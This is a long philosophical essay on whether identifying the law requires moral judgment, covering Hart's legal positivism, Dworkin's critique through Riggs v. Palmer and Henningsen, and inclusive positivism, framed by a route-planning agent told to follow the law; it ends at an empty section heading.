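# Does identifying the law require moral judgment? Legal positivism, Dworkin and AI told to follow the law

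## What it means to identify the law

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about the relation between law and morality. One practical question in that argument is whether a person can find out what the law is without judging what is right. Legal positivists think that what the law is ultimately depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, what courts decided and what officials treat as binding. The English jurists Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and John Austin (1790–1859) developed the view, and most of its defenders now start from the version put forward by the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1907–1992). Opponents of positivism include an older natural law tradition and the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that moral considerations always help determine what the law is.

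Suppose a delivery firm uses an agent to plan routes through a town and gives it one standing instruction, to follow the law. The agent might be a person or a computer program; some legal scholars now want AI agents that refuse illegal orders. The quickest route crosses a public park, and a sign at the gate reads "No vehicles". To comply, the agent must find out whether somebody with the power to make this rule did make it, whether anybody has since repealed it, and whether it covers a cargo bicycle. None of these looks like a moral question, but philosophers disagree about whether answering them requires moral judgment and, if so, at which step.

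### Four questions

Identifying the law means working out what law is in force. Whether that law is good is a separate question, though the two are easily confused. The park rule, for example, may be bad if it pushes vans onto a street with a school. Whether to obey the law is another question, since a driver with an injured child in the van might reasonably break a rule that is both valid and sensible. Finally, a judge needs some way to decide cases that the law leaves open.

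A person can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the example of ancient Athens. A reader today can know that Athenian law included ostracism without knowing whether the practice was justified, because they know too little about its effects.

Austin stated the first separation as "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another". *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) explains why Austin and Bentham cared so much about it. Bentham had two opponents in mind. An anarchist argues that a rule ought not to be law, therefore is not law and may be ignored. A reactionary argues that a rule is law, therefore is as it ought to be and deserves no criticism. Both confuse the existence of a law with its merit. Bentham wanted citizens to recognize that a rule could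 be law and still be bad, and then decide what to do about it.

### The rule of recognition

Austin thought that laws were the general commands of a sovereign, a person or body whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart kept Austin's separation of law from morality but rejected the idea that laws are commands. A gunman who demands a wallet also gives an order backed by a threat, and the victim may be obliged to hand the wallet over, but nobody would say that the victim had an obligation to do so. Laws that let people make wills and contracts also fit Austin's account badly, since they order no one to do anything. And a legislature makes law only by following rules about how to legislate, which cannot be its own commands.

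Hart's replacement begins with a thought experiment in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The chapter describes a community that has only primary rules, which tell people what they must do, such as keep promises, or must not do, such as steal or use violence. A small, close-knit group might manage with these rules alone. In a larger group, people who disagreed about what the rules were would have no authoritative source to consult. The rules could change only slowly, as habits formed or faded, and disputes over whether someone had broken a rule could go on forever.

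Secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules, solve these problems. Rules of adjudication empower people to decide whether a rule has been broken. Rules of change empower people to enact and repeal rules. The rule of recognition specifies the features that mark a rule as one of the community's own. In an early society it might amount to no more than a list carved on a monument, as long as people treat the list as the proper way of settling doubts. A modern rule of recognition is more complicated. It typically refers to a constitution, statutes and judicial precedents, and ranks them, so that in England a statute overrides a conflicting precedent.

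Hart illustrates the rule in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the book's next chapter. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because the council made it using the powers and following the procedure set out in an order by the Minister of Health. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister to make it. The statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule supplies a test for that last rule. Hart denies that lawyers merely assume it is valid. He holds that it is neither valid nor invalid, much as the metre bar in Paris, the standard for measuring a metre, was itself neither correct nor incorrect. Whether the rule exists is a question of fact, which depends on whether courts and officials actually identify the law that way. They seldom state the rule, but it shows in their practice, as a scoring rule shows in what players and umpires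 count as a goal.

Ordinary citizens need not know the tests that officials use to identify law. On Hart's account, a legal system exists when officials accept those tests as a common standard for their own conduct and people generally obey the rules that pass them. A person can also report a system's law without approving of the system. A foreign observer can state that the English recognise as law whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts, and can work out from that what English law requires, without accepting any of it.

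The agent at the park gate therefore starts identifying the law by tracing the candidate rule to its source. It looks for the body that made the rule, then for the power under which that body acted, and continues until it reaches a rule that officials simply practise. None of these steps requires a moral judgment unless the officials' practice itself includes a moral test, and positivists disagree about whether it can.

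### Open texture and discretion

Tracing the by-law back to Parliament establishes that the park rule is law, but not whether a cargo bicycle is a vehicle. Hart made the rule famous in the 1958 article by using it to illustrate this second question, and experimenters have since put it to lay people. A general word has a core of settled meaning, and "vehicle" plainly covers a motor car. Hart calls the debatable cases around this core the penumbra. They include bicycles, roller skates, aeroplanes and a toy car with an electric motor, all of which share some features with the plain case and lack others.

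*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of *The Concept of Law*, calls this feature of rules their open texture and argues that better drafting can reduce it but never remove it. Rules for interpreting rules cannot remove it either, because they too consist of general words. More fundamentally, lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their aims are partly unformed. The people who banned cars from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience, but they had not considered whether it also mattered more than the pleasure of children in toy cars, so somebody has to choose when that question comes up.

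Hart calls this choice discretion. A judge asks whether the toy car is enough like the plain case in the respects that matter, and can give good reasons either way, but the rule does not determine the answer. Some judges hide the choice from themselves. They might notice that a car normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself, and then insist that anything with all three features is a vehicle and anything else is not. This definition bans the toy car but allows bicycles and aeroplanes. Hart objects that logic did not require those three features and that the judge chose them without considering the rule's purpose.

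Some legal standards settle few cases in advance. A statute may require a utility to charge a "fair rate", for example, or the law of negligence may require "reasonable care". Hart still finds clear cases at the extremes, such as a rate so high that it exploits the public's need for a vital service. Between the extremes, the official who sets the rate must strike a compromise among competing interests, and Hart sees no point in treating one figure as the only correct answer.

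Hart argues that judges can use discretion without making a moral judgment. A judge in the penumbra decides by some idea of what the law ought to be, but "ought" need not be a moral word. A Nazi court choosing the sentence that would best terrify the public was deciding intelligently and for a purpose, though the purpose was vile. This example is effective against the view that purposive judging is moral judging. It is less effective against a critic who says that the aims guiding a good judge are already part of the law, so that the judge is still finding law where Hart thinks the judge is making it. Hart admits that this description cannot be refuted. He takes it as an invitation to revise the concept of a legal rule, and he declines because the revision would make every legal question look like a borderline one. Much of the later dispute is about whether he was right to decline.

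The Harvard jurist Lon Fuller challenged the core cases in Fuller (1958), *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply to Hart. He asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. According to Schauer (2008), *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller wanted the example to prove that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. One unusual case seems too little to prove that. It does give a reason to think that readers consult a rule's purpose even where its words look plain. But a purpose such as keeping the park quiet can be a fact about the lawmakers, and a reader may discover it without sharing it.

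Hart also means something narrower by "discretion" than the word suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* separates three senses that Dworkin identified: using judgment to apply a standard, having the last word, and being free of any legal standard. Dworkin took positivists to mean the third, and objected that lawyers in hard cases never argue as though the judge had that freedom. Hart needs only the weaker claim that existing law sometimes permits more than one outcome. A judge may face many legal constraints, and may settle only the dispute at hand, and still have a choice between outcomes. A legal system could remove that choice by requiring judges to refer unregulated points back to the legislature.

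### Grounds, evidence and causes

Dworkin called the more basic facts that make a statement of law true its "grounds", and philosophers now state the dispute in those terms. If driving in the park is illegal, one ground is that the council passed a by-law.

The grounds of a law, which make it law, differ from its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) gives the example of a queen who imposes a tax to pay for a war. The war helps explain why she gave the order, but it is not part of what makes the tax law. On Austin's theory, the tax is law partly because she commanded it. Grounds also differ from evidence. Hart observes that courts usually accept an official copy of a statute as sufficient proof that the legislature enacted it. If the archive holding that copy burned down, the statute would still be law, but its enactment would be harder to prove.

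Chilovi and Pavlakos (2019) make the idea more exact in *Law-determination as Grounding*. Facts fully ground another fact when they completely account for it on their own. They partially ground it when they belong to a larger set of facts that fully grounds it. Grounding runs only from more basic facts to less basic ones, and it holds between facts at the same time, whereas a cause comes before its effect.

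Chilovi and Pavlakos take from the legal philosopher Mark Greenberg an argument that we cannot test positivism by asking whether the law could differ while all the social facts stayed the same. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, so if cruelty is wrong, it is wrong in every possible world. Truths that never vary cannot account for differences in the law. So even if moral truths did help to make the law, two societies with different laws would always differ in their social facts as well, as positivists predict. Since both sides expect the same result, we can decide between them only by asking what makes the law what it is.

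Given the distinction between grounds and evidence, identifying the law "requires moral judgment" if a full justification of a statement of law, traced down to its grounds without relying on anyone else's conclusions, must contain a moral premise. Even if Dworkin is right, the agent could learn whether bicycles may enter the park by asking a reliable solicitor, without any moral reasoning. A strict positivist, meanwhile, might doubt a rumour that parliament had legalised torture because its members are decent people. That moral judgment is evidence about what happened in parliament, not part of what makes the law.

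### The three positions

Jiménez (2023), in *Legal Positivism for Legal Officials*, sets out the standard classification in these terms. All the parties agree that social facts are among the grounds of law. They differ over moral facts:

- Non-positivists, Dworkin among them, hold that moral facts always help to determine what the law is.
- Inclusive positivists hold that moral facts can help to determine the law, but only in a system whose social practices give them that role.
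- Exclusive positivists hold that moral facts never help to determine the law.

The United States Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments. For an inclusive positivist, the lawfulness of a punishment may depend on whether it really is cruel, because American legal practice has made cruelty a test. An exclusive positivist says that the clause directs judges to reason about cruelty but does not make the morality of cruelty part of the law. Dworkin would bring in moral considerations even when a clause contains no moral terms, such as one about parking.

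Jiménez concedes that the scheme distorts the debate in several ways, and defends a variant in which law has only social grounds, though these may require judges to do some constrained moral reasoning. The scheme is still useful because it makes clear what each side must show. One genuine case of law with a moral ground would refute exclusive positivism, while a non-positivist must show that there are moral grounds in every legal system, including wicked ones.

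### Two confusions

When positivists call a rule valid law, they mean that it belongs to a legal system, and they leave open what anyone should do about it. No leading positivist has held that everyone should obey the law because it is the law, though people often attribute that view to them. Bentham and Austin thought that whether to obey depends on the consequences, and accepted that disobedience is sometimes right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart recognised at most a limited duty to obey, grounded in fairness, which does not extend to unfair or pointless laws. Joseph Raz, the most influential exclusive positivist, denied that there is any general duty to obey, even in a just state.

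Critics of positivism can accept that some unjust statutes are law, though the German jurist Gustav Radbruch came close to denying that any are. He had been a positivist before the Nazi period, but concluded after it that no enactment could be valid if it violated basic principles of humanity. Hart tested this view against the case of a woman who, in 1944, reported her husband's insults about Hitler to the authorities because she wanted to be rid of him. A court sentenced him to death, though he went to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. According to Hart, it did so by refusing to treat the Nazi statute as law, but he later accepted that this account of the court's reasoning was wrong and that the case should stand as a hypothetical. Hart would have preferred either to let her go or to punish her under an openly retrospective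 statute, so that everybody could see which principle the country was giving up.

Few critics of positivism now follow Radbruch even that far. Thomas Aquinas, Fuller, the natural lawyer John Finnis and Dworkin all accept that law can be unjust. This is consistent with their criticism of positivism, because moral facts can help determine what the law is without guaranteeing that it is good. Dworkin's judge looks for the best moral justification available for a community's past decisions, and if the community is cruel, even the best one may not be very good.

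## Dworkin's first argument: judges apply principles that no one enacted

If Hart is right, a lawyer can identify any law by tracing it to its source, as with the park rule and the council's powers. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) objected that judges also rely on principles, such as that nobody may profit from their own wrong. He argued that no test of origin identifies which principles count as law. His two main examples were a New York dispute over a will and a New Jersey dispute over a car.

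### Riggs v. Palmer

On 13 August 1880 Francis Palmer, a widowed farmer, made a will. He left small sums to his two daughters, Mrs. Riggs and Mrs. Preston, and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. Palmer remarried in 1882 and showed some intention of changing it. Elmer was sixteen and knew what the will left him. According to the judgment, which City Tech OpenLab's *Riggs v. Palmer* (2024) reprints in part, Elmer poisoned his grandfather to prevent the change and to get the property sooner.

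A court convicted Elmer of second-degree murder, and he served four years. His aunts sued to stop him inheriting. New York's statutes set out how a person could make, alter or revoke a will, and made no exception for an heir who murdered the person who made it. Elmer's side argued that the will was in proper form and so had to take effect as written. The lower courts agreed. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), the New York Supreme Court suggested that the case might prompt lawmakers to bar murderers from inheriting, but held that judges could not do so themselves.

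The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that decision in 1889. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* quotes the opinions at length. Judge Robert Earl conceded for the majority that the statutes, if "literally construed", gave Elmer the property, but he gave two reasons for withholding it. The first was that the legislature could never have intended a murderer to benefit. Earl borrowed a method from Francis Bacon, in which the judge imagines asking the lawmaker about the case and supplies the answer an upright and reasonable man would have given. The second was that "general, fundamental maxims of the common law" control the effect of all statutes and contracts, and under those maxims no one may acquire property by their own crime.

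Dworkin's argument depends on the second reason, because a positivist can treat the first as an inquiry into what the legislature intended, which is a social fact. Bacon's method requires somewhat more than that inquiry, though, since a judge needs a view about uprightness to know what an upright lawmaker would have answered.

Judge Gray dissented. He wrote that he would have liked to follow his conscience, but the legislature had laid down exactly how people may make and revoke wills and had left the courts no room to adjust the results. He argued that by disinheriting Elmer, the court was in effect writing a new will for Palmer, who might not have chosen his daughters as beneficiaries. It was also adding to the punishment that the criminal law had fixed. Earl replied to the complaint about punishment that the court took nothing from Elmer that he already owned, and only refused to let him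 acquire property by murder.

### Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors

In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery she was driving at about 20 miles an hour when she heard a loud noise, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car ran into a brick wall. The couple sued the dealer and the manufacturer, Chrysler. The back of the order form had 65 lines of fine print, which Mr. Henningsen had not read. One clause limited Chrysler's obligation to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles and excluded all other warranties.

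The established law seemed to favour Chrysler. People who sign a contract without reading it are generally bound by it, and New Jersey's sales statute allowed the parties to exclude a warranty by express agreement. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Justice Francis accepted both points but still found for the Henningsens. He reasoned that freedom of contract has limits, and that this buyer had no chance to bargain. Every large American carmaker used the same clause, and the three biggest made 93.5 per cent of the country's passenger cars in 1958. He added that carmakers have a "special obligation" to the public because cars are common and dangerous. He also quoted a passage saying that courts will not let themselves become "instruments of inequity and injustice". Odgers, in *Sales*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, writes that the court held the exclusion invalid as against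 public policy and held that the implied warranty protected the buyer's family as well as the buyer.

### The argument in four steps

Dworkin drew a general argument from these cases:

1. Courts treat some principles as law that binds them. A judge who ignored the principle against profiting from wrongdoing would be making a legal mistake.
2. Principles do not work as rules do. If a rule requires three witnesses for a will, a will with two witnesses is invalid and nothing remains to be weighed. A principle counts in favour of a result, with more or less weight, and other principles may outweigh it.
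3. A principle binds judges because of its moral content. It does not owe its force to a legislature or court that laid it down.
4. A test that identifies law by its origin therefore misses some of the law, and a rule of recognition of the kind Hart described cannot be the whole test.

Dworkin (1972), in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, restated this as a dilemma. A positivist can say that judges who appeal to principles are using their discretion and not applying law, or can look for a more complicated test that officials share and that picks out the legal principles. Dworkin thought both replies failed.

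### Whether a principle that binds judges must be law

Judges have a duty to apply many standards that are not part of their own legal system. A New York court deciding a contract dispute under French law must apply French law correctly, but that does not make French law part of New York law. Similarly, a judge must add up damages correctly, though arithmetic is not law. So the judges in *Riggs* could have been bound to consider the principle against profiting from wrongdoing even if it was a moral principle and not part of New York law.

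So the fact that judges must use a standard does not by itself show that the standard is law. Dworkin replied that the principle in *Riggs* overrode the result that the statute's words required, rather than just helping the court with a question the statute left open. He argued that if judges may set statutes aside because of standards that are not law, it is hard to see how the statutes bind them. A positivist can answer that a legal system may give its courts a limited power to depart from a rule, and that the rule binds them whenever the power does not apply.

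The two sides also partly disagree about the word "law". Dworkin admitted in 1972 that a positivist could win by defining "law" as only those standards that pass a commonly recognised test. He was using what he took to be the ordinary concept, on which law consists of the standards that fix the rights and duties a government must enforce through its courts. But that concept looks too broad, because it seems to make French contract law part of New York's law whenever a New York court has to enforce it, and few lawyers would describe the case that way.

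The Historical Society of the New York Courts discusses a 2024 book on *Riggs* by William Meyer, who suggests that the majority acted out of moral outrage that Elmer would profit after so short a sentence. If he is right, the judges may have used the maxims to justify a decision they had reached on other grounds, and the opinion is weaker evidence that they felt bound by a principle. Gray's dissent is still some evidence for Dworkin's view, because the judges disagreed about what the law required and neither opinion treats them as free to choose the outcome.

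### Rules and principles

The law often lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may acquire a right to cross it. A full statement of a rule would include its exceptions, but Dworkin denied that such cases are exceptions of this kind to the principle that no one may profit from their own wrong. In his view, the principle gives a reason for one result, and it still holds when other reasons outweigh it, as they do in these cases.

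In an NYU Law lecture (2025), Jeremy Waldron draws a similar contrast. A legal rule has a settled text specifying what people must do under certain conditions. A legal principle identifies a kind of outcome as just or unjust but doesn't settle the case, and lawyers can formulate it in several ways. Waldron also distinguishes legal principles from moral ones because legal principles are shaped for use in law.

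*Riggs* itself fits poorly with a sharp distinction between rules and principles. If the statute of wills applied in an all-or-nothing way, Elmer should have inherited once the court accepted that the will was valid. Even if the statute had an unstated exception for murderers, as Dworkin could say, the court found that exception by considering how much the maxim mattered, so the rule's effect depended on weight, just as a principle's does. Christie's *The Model of Principles* (1968) attacked the whole framework of rules and principles soon after Dworkin proposed it, and Raz criticised it in 1972. Hart later treated the difference as one of degree. He had never meant to leave principles out, and his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* begins by naming "general rules, standards, and principles" as the main instrument of social control.

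Dworkin can give up the sharp distinction between rules and principles without losing much. The claim that threatens positivism is that some legal standards bind judges without having a source, and that could be true even if rules and principles differ only in degree.

Dworkin needs more support for his further claim that principles remove the judge's discretion. David Brink, in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015), points out that principles have an open texture too. *Riggs* may be easy once a court accepts that nobody should profit from their own wrong, but in *Henningsen* people could reasonably disagree about whether the contract exploited the buyer. Adding principles to the law therefore does not show that every case has a right answer.

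Brink thinks Dworkin should instead question Hart's assumption that a general word settles nothing where its application is controversial. He imagines an old regulation on handling toxic substances. Its drafters may have been wrong about which substances are toxic, and later courts may disagree, but the correct application depends on chemistry and biology. If "unfair" works the same way, a principle can have a correct application even when judges disagree about it. That is a lot to assume, because chemists have agreed methods for settling what is toxic, and moral philosophers have no comparable methods for settling what is unfair.

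### Whether the principles had sources

The principles in both cases had more legal history than Dworkin suggests. Earl presented his principles as long-standing common-law maxims. He also relied on an 1886 United States Supreme Court decision that a man who insured another person's life and then murdered him could not collect the insurance. Francis cited the policy of the sales statute and a long line of decisions in which courts had refused to enforce exclusions of liability, including some printed on baggage checks and parking tickets.

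Raz built a general reply on facts like these. When many judges over time cite a principle as one they must take into account, their practice is a social rule, which he called a judicial custom. A positivist can add such customs to the test for law. The principle in *Riggs* now has a source. Most American courts at first rejected the decision as judicial overreach, but by 2001 Judge Ciparick of the same New York court referred simply to "the doctrine of *Riggs v Palmer*" and asked whether it also disinherits the killer's own heirs.

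Dworkin made two objections to judicial custom. First, judges who all accept a principle still disagree about its weight, as the dissent in *Riggs* shows, so custom cannot settle what the principle requires. Second, some principles are new. He noted that no court before *Henningsen* had formulated anything quite like the special responsibility of car manufacturers.

The principle was new. Francis acknowledged in the opinion that courts had not yet stated a general principle against forcing such a thin warranty on buyers, and the passage about instruments of injustice came from a dissent. This is a problem for Dworkin too, because if no court had stated the principle, this court might have been making it. The New Jersey judiciary describes *Henningsen* as history-making and explains that by the 1950s many people thought the ground rules had to change. That sounds as if the court made new law,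 though a court can also change accepted doctrine by correcting a mistake about what the law already required.

A further argument in the 1972 article applies even to principles that judges have cited for centuries. Dworkin distinguished two ways a community can agree on a duty. Men may think they have a duty to take off their hats in church only because everyone does it, which he called conventional morality. They may also agree that lying is wrong but would think so even if most people lied, which he called concurrent morality. If judges regard the principle against profiting from wrongdoing as they regard the duty not to lie, their agreement is not their reason for applying it. Their many citations would then be evidence that the principle is sound, but they would not be what makes it law.

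This is a gap in the argument from judicial custom, but it leaves open which kind of agreement judges have. Earl's opinion contains evidence for both kinds. He said that public policy dictates the maxims, which is a reason drawn from their content. He also said that all civilised countries follow them and that no statute had displaced them, which are facts about practice.

### Whether any shared test could capture them

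The philosopher Rolf Sartorius accepted that principles bind judges and used this against Dworkin. He argued that if some principles are law and others are not, there must be a test that separates them. Dworkin had even suggested one when he said that lawyers defend a legal principle by citing the cases and statutes that support it.

In reply, Dworkin asked his readers to imagine collecting every plainly valid rule in an American state and working out which theory, or set of principles, would best justify them all. He proposed that a principle is law if it belongs to the soundest theory of this kind. He accepted that this is a test for law. But Hart had claimed that judges share a social rule that settles what they must treat as law, and lawyers who apply Dworkin's test will disagree about which theory is soundest. To defend an answer, they must argue about matters such as the proper role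 of courts in a democracy, so two judges could apply the test conscientiously and identify different law.

Hart allowed that the rule of recognition could be uncertain in places. British judges might disagree, for example, about whether Parliament can pass a statute that later Parliaments may repeal only by a two-thirds majority. Dworkin thought this concession defeated Hart's theory. If the rule consists of what judges agree in doing, he argued, there is no rule where they disagree. That would not make them free to choose, because judges on both sides would think they had a duty and would disagree only about what it was. He compared them to a vegetarian who believes that nobody has a right to kill animals for food and knows that most people disagree.

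How much this damages Hart's theory depends on how common such disagreements are. Dworkin believed they arise whenever appeal courts decide difficult cases. But those courts see an unusual sample, since people seldom pay to litigate a point on which every lawyer agrees. Hart's rule could fail in many appeals and still identify most of the law that people follow day to day.

Dworkin disowned the view that law consists of Hart's rules plus a set of moral principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism*, though readers often take his early work to mean this. The test of the soundest theory already points towards his later view that the law as a whole follows from the interpretation that best fits and justifies past legal practice.

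### Two ways out for positivists

Inclusive positivists can accept that the principle in *Riggs* was law because of its moral merit. If New York judges in the 1880s regularly read statutes as subject to basic principles of fairness, that practice was a social fact, and on this view it made those principles part of New York law. A lawyer advising Elmer would then have needed some moral judgment to tell him whether he could inherit.

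Exclusive positivists think Elmer's legal position depends on whether a source had already adopted the maxim against profiting from crime. If earlier New York decisions had adopted it, those decisions made it law, and Elmer's lawyer could have found it by reading them. If no source had adopted it, and the legislature's intentions did not exclude murderers, Elmer was legally entitled to the farm when his grandfather died. In that case, on their view, the Court of Appeals changed the law in 1889 and applied the change to him.

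## Inclusive positivism: moral tests where legal practice adopts them

According to Shapiro (2007), in *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate*, most positivists answered Dworkin by defending inclusive positivism. The American philosopher Jules Coleman gave one of the best-known statements of the position in his article *Negative and Positive Positivism* (1982), and restated it in 1991.

### How a moral test becomes a legal test

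The restatement, Coleman (1991), *Rules and Social Facts*, separates two claims. Negative positivism holds only that law need not pass a moral test, because there could be a legal system whose officials never ask whether a rule is good when they decide whether it is law. Coleman thinks this claim is irrefutable but not very interesting, since it describes no feature that all legal systems share. Positive positivism adds a claim Coleman takes from Hart, that in every legal system it is a social fact which rule of recognition is in force.

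Neither claim limits the tests that a rule of recognition may contain. Officials might count a statute as law whenever the legislature has passed it, or they might require that it also be fair. If they require fairness, a person identifying the law must first find out that officials use this test, which can be done by watching courts, and then judge whether the statute is fair. Raz agrees that law rests on social facts but thinks every test of law must refer to such facts too, since rules that people could identify only by moral argument could not guide them with authority.

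Coleman accepts even the extreme case, in which officials adopt the rule that a norm is law if, and only if, it belongs to the correct morality. Schauer objected that law is always a subset of a community's norms. Coleman replies that this is very likely true of most communities, but only because of the rules of recognition they happen to have. Even if law and morality had the same content somewhere, a norm there would be moral because the correct moral theory included it, and law because officials had adopted that test. The reply is consistent, but it means positivism can explain little about the content of law. Coleman welcomes this result. He thinks positivist theory should show how thin the concept of law is, and that people who want to know more about a legal system must study its practices.

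Hart's answer to Dworkin's criticism appeared in print only in 1994, two years after his death, as a postscript to the second edition of *The Concept of Law*. In it he wrote that a rule of recognition may test laws for "their conformity with substantive moral values or principles", and he called his view soft positivism. Coleman, who prefers the name "incorporationism", later observed that Hart had embraced the position Coleman had been developing since 1982.

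### Tests that exclude rules and tests that create them

A moral test can be a necessary condition of legal validity, so that an unjust rule is not law even if the legislature enacted it. It can also be sufficient, so that a just principle is law even if nobody enacted it. A Canadian case, described in Waluchow's *Constitutional Rights and Democracy* (2013), helps to separate the two. A statute let the government issue a security certificate against a foreign national or permanent resident it considered a threat, which exposed that person to deportation. A federal judge had to confirm that the certificate was reasonable, but could hear the case in private without the person present, and could withhold some or all of the evidence from them and their lawyer.

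In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), a man named in a security certificate persuaded the Supreme Court of Canada that the certificate procedure violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 7 of the Charter allows the state to take away a person's liberty only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". Parliament had passed the statute in the ordinary way. An inclusive positivist can say that this was not enough to make the procedure valid, because Canadian officials also accept fundamental justice, a moral standard, as a necessary condition of validity.

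Suppose that justice entitles anyone named in a certificate to a lawyer with security clearance who can see all the evidence, and that no statute or court decision has provided for one. If Canadian officials treated justice as a sufficient condition of validity, this entitlement would already be law. If they treated it only as a necessary condition, a court could refuse to apply the unfair procedure, but someone would still have to enact a better one.

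A charter of rights blurs this contrast, because section 7 both limits statutes and grants a right. A lawyer could argue that the right to see the evidence through a cleared lawyer follows from section 7 together with the truth about justice. Shapiro gives a simpler example of the same reasoning. Suppose a legal source imposes a general duty of reasonable care, and moral reasoning shows that reasonable care requires homeowners to clear snow from the pavement outside. Some positivists conclude that homeowners have a legal duty to do so.

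Coleman accepts both kinds of test. In a definition quoted in Bix (1999), *Patrolling the Boundaries*, he allows moral principles to count as law "in virtue of their status as moral principles" if the rule of recognition provides for it. The position of Wil Waluchow, who defended the view at length in *Inclusive Legal Positivism* (1994), is less clear. His encyclopedia entry, Waluchow (2001), *Legal positivism, inclusive versus exclusive*, mentions only that a norm's validity may depend on its consistency with moral principles, which would make consistency a necessary condition. Bix, though, treats the 1994 book's definition as similar to Coleman's. Hart's word "conformity" also suggests a necessary condition, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory allows a rule of recognition that requires judges to decide cases exactly as Dworkin recommends. Such a rule would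 make some principles law even though nobody had enacted them.

The choice affects how well inclusive positivism answers Dworkin. A test that only excludes rules cannot make any principle law, so a positivist who wants to agree with him about *Riggs* and *Henningsen* needs the sufficient version. One who accepts only the necessary version could say that New York courts gave effect to a statute only where the result was not grossly unjust. Bix reports that Waluchow's book distinguishes a law's validity from a court's duty to apply it. A positivist could therefore also say that the statute of wills was valid throughout, but that the court had a duty not to apply it in Elmer's favour.

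The Charter also provides good evidence that moral tests depend on official practice. Under section 33, Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a statute operates despite section 7 and certain other rights. The declaration lasts five years, and the legislature can renew it. If Parliament had made one for the certificate procedure, the secret hearings would have been just as unfair, but the statute would have operated despite section 7. Inclusive positivists can explain this easily, since officials accept the override along with the rights. A follower of Dworkin could reply that the override has this effect only because principles of democracy justify respecting it.

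### Whose morality the test refers to

A test of "justice" could refer to what is really just or to what a community believes is just. Bix calls these critical and conventional morality. If section 7 referred to Canadian opinion, a judge could apply it by consulting surveys, without making a moral judgment. An exclusive positivist could accept such a test too, because people's opinions are social facts. If section 7 refers to what is really just, the judge has to work out what justice requires, and most Canadians might be wrong about it.

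In the postscript, Hart argued that legal theory should leave open whether moral judgments can be objectively true. If they cannot, a clause about justice contains no answer for judges to discover, and can only direct them to make law according to their best moral judgment. He thought judges would have the same duty either way. Under his soft positivism, then, moral tests can settle what the law already is only if there are objective moral truths.

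Waluchow later developed an alternative to both readings. In *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review* (2007), he argues that judges applying a charter should apply the community's own moral commitments, which can differ from its opinions. This is his answer to critics who say that such judges replace the views of elected legislators with their own. Stoljar (2009), in *Waluchow on Moral Opinions and Moral Commitments*, explains the difference with Waluchow's example of a drunk man who demands to drive home although he knows that doing so goes against his deepest convictions. Friends who take his keys override his stated wish, but they act on commitments that are also his.

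Waluchow applies the same reasoning to an imaginary democracy whose majority wants to ban a small minority from using the only language its members speak. The majority may be acting out of fear or prejudice, or may not realise how much harm the ban would do. Waluchow holds that an authentic wish must be sincere, rest on adequate knowledge and be consistent with a person's or community's basic values. He concludes that the wish for a ban is inauthentic, because it conflicts with the country's commitment to treating everyone as an equal.

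Judges may enforce an even narrower set of commitments, which Waluchow calls the community's constitutional morality. It includes only those true commitments that are "in some way tied to its constitutional law and practices". O'Brien (2015), in *Charter Interpretation, Judicial Review and a Community's Constitutional Morality*, gives the example of same-sex marriage, which she says went against popular feeling in Canada before it became legal. On Waluchow's account, judges could find support for it in the Charter's guarantee of equality, in laws against racism and sexism, and in earlier rulings that gave spousal benefits to same-sex couples.

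### Whether finding those commitments takes moral judgment

Waluchow's *On the Neutrality of Charter Reasoning* calls constitutional morality "a kind of positive morality", meaning one that a community actually holds. It seems a judge could simply describe such a morality. Unlike Dworkin, who looks for the principles that best justify a community's law, Waluchow looks for those that explain it, whether or not they are morally good. He accepts that racist norms underlay much South African law in the early twentieth century.

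Stoljar doubts that judges can find constitutional morality by description alone. Her first objection is that prejudice, unlike drunkenness, need not impair a person's reasoning, since a bigot may be sober, sincere and consistent. If Waluchow classes prejudiced wishes as inauthentic just because they are prejudiced, he is applying a moral test and calling it a test of authenticity. Her second objection is that interpreting a bill of rights involves evaluating and justifying, so judges cannot merely report what the community wants.

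O'Brien replies that Stoljar misunderstands what the distinction between opinions and commitments is for. She points out that Waluchow cannot be treating all prejudice as inauthentic, because he says that apartheid laws represented genuine commitments. She seems right on this point. In the language example, the ban fails because the country already accepts equality, and a country that had never accepted it would have no such conflict.

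The second objection is harder to answer. Canadian law contained commitments to equality, but it also defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman. A judge who finds that the two conflict must decide which one the community should give up. The judge can't decide this by counting the statutes and precedents on each side, because some commitments are more basic than others.

Still, a judge can decide which commitment is more basic without relying on their own moral views. A foreign scholar who thought equality a mistake could study Canadian law and conclude that equality mattered more in it than the traditional definition of marriage. The scholar would need to be good at moral reasoning, but all the premises would be about what Canadians are committed to. If those commitments support two answers equally well, however, the judge must either use their own moral judgment or accept that the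 community's morality does not settle the question.

### How judges can share a test and disagree about it

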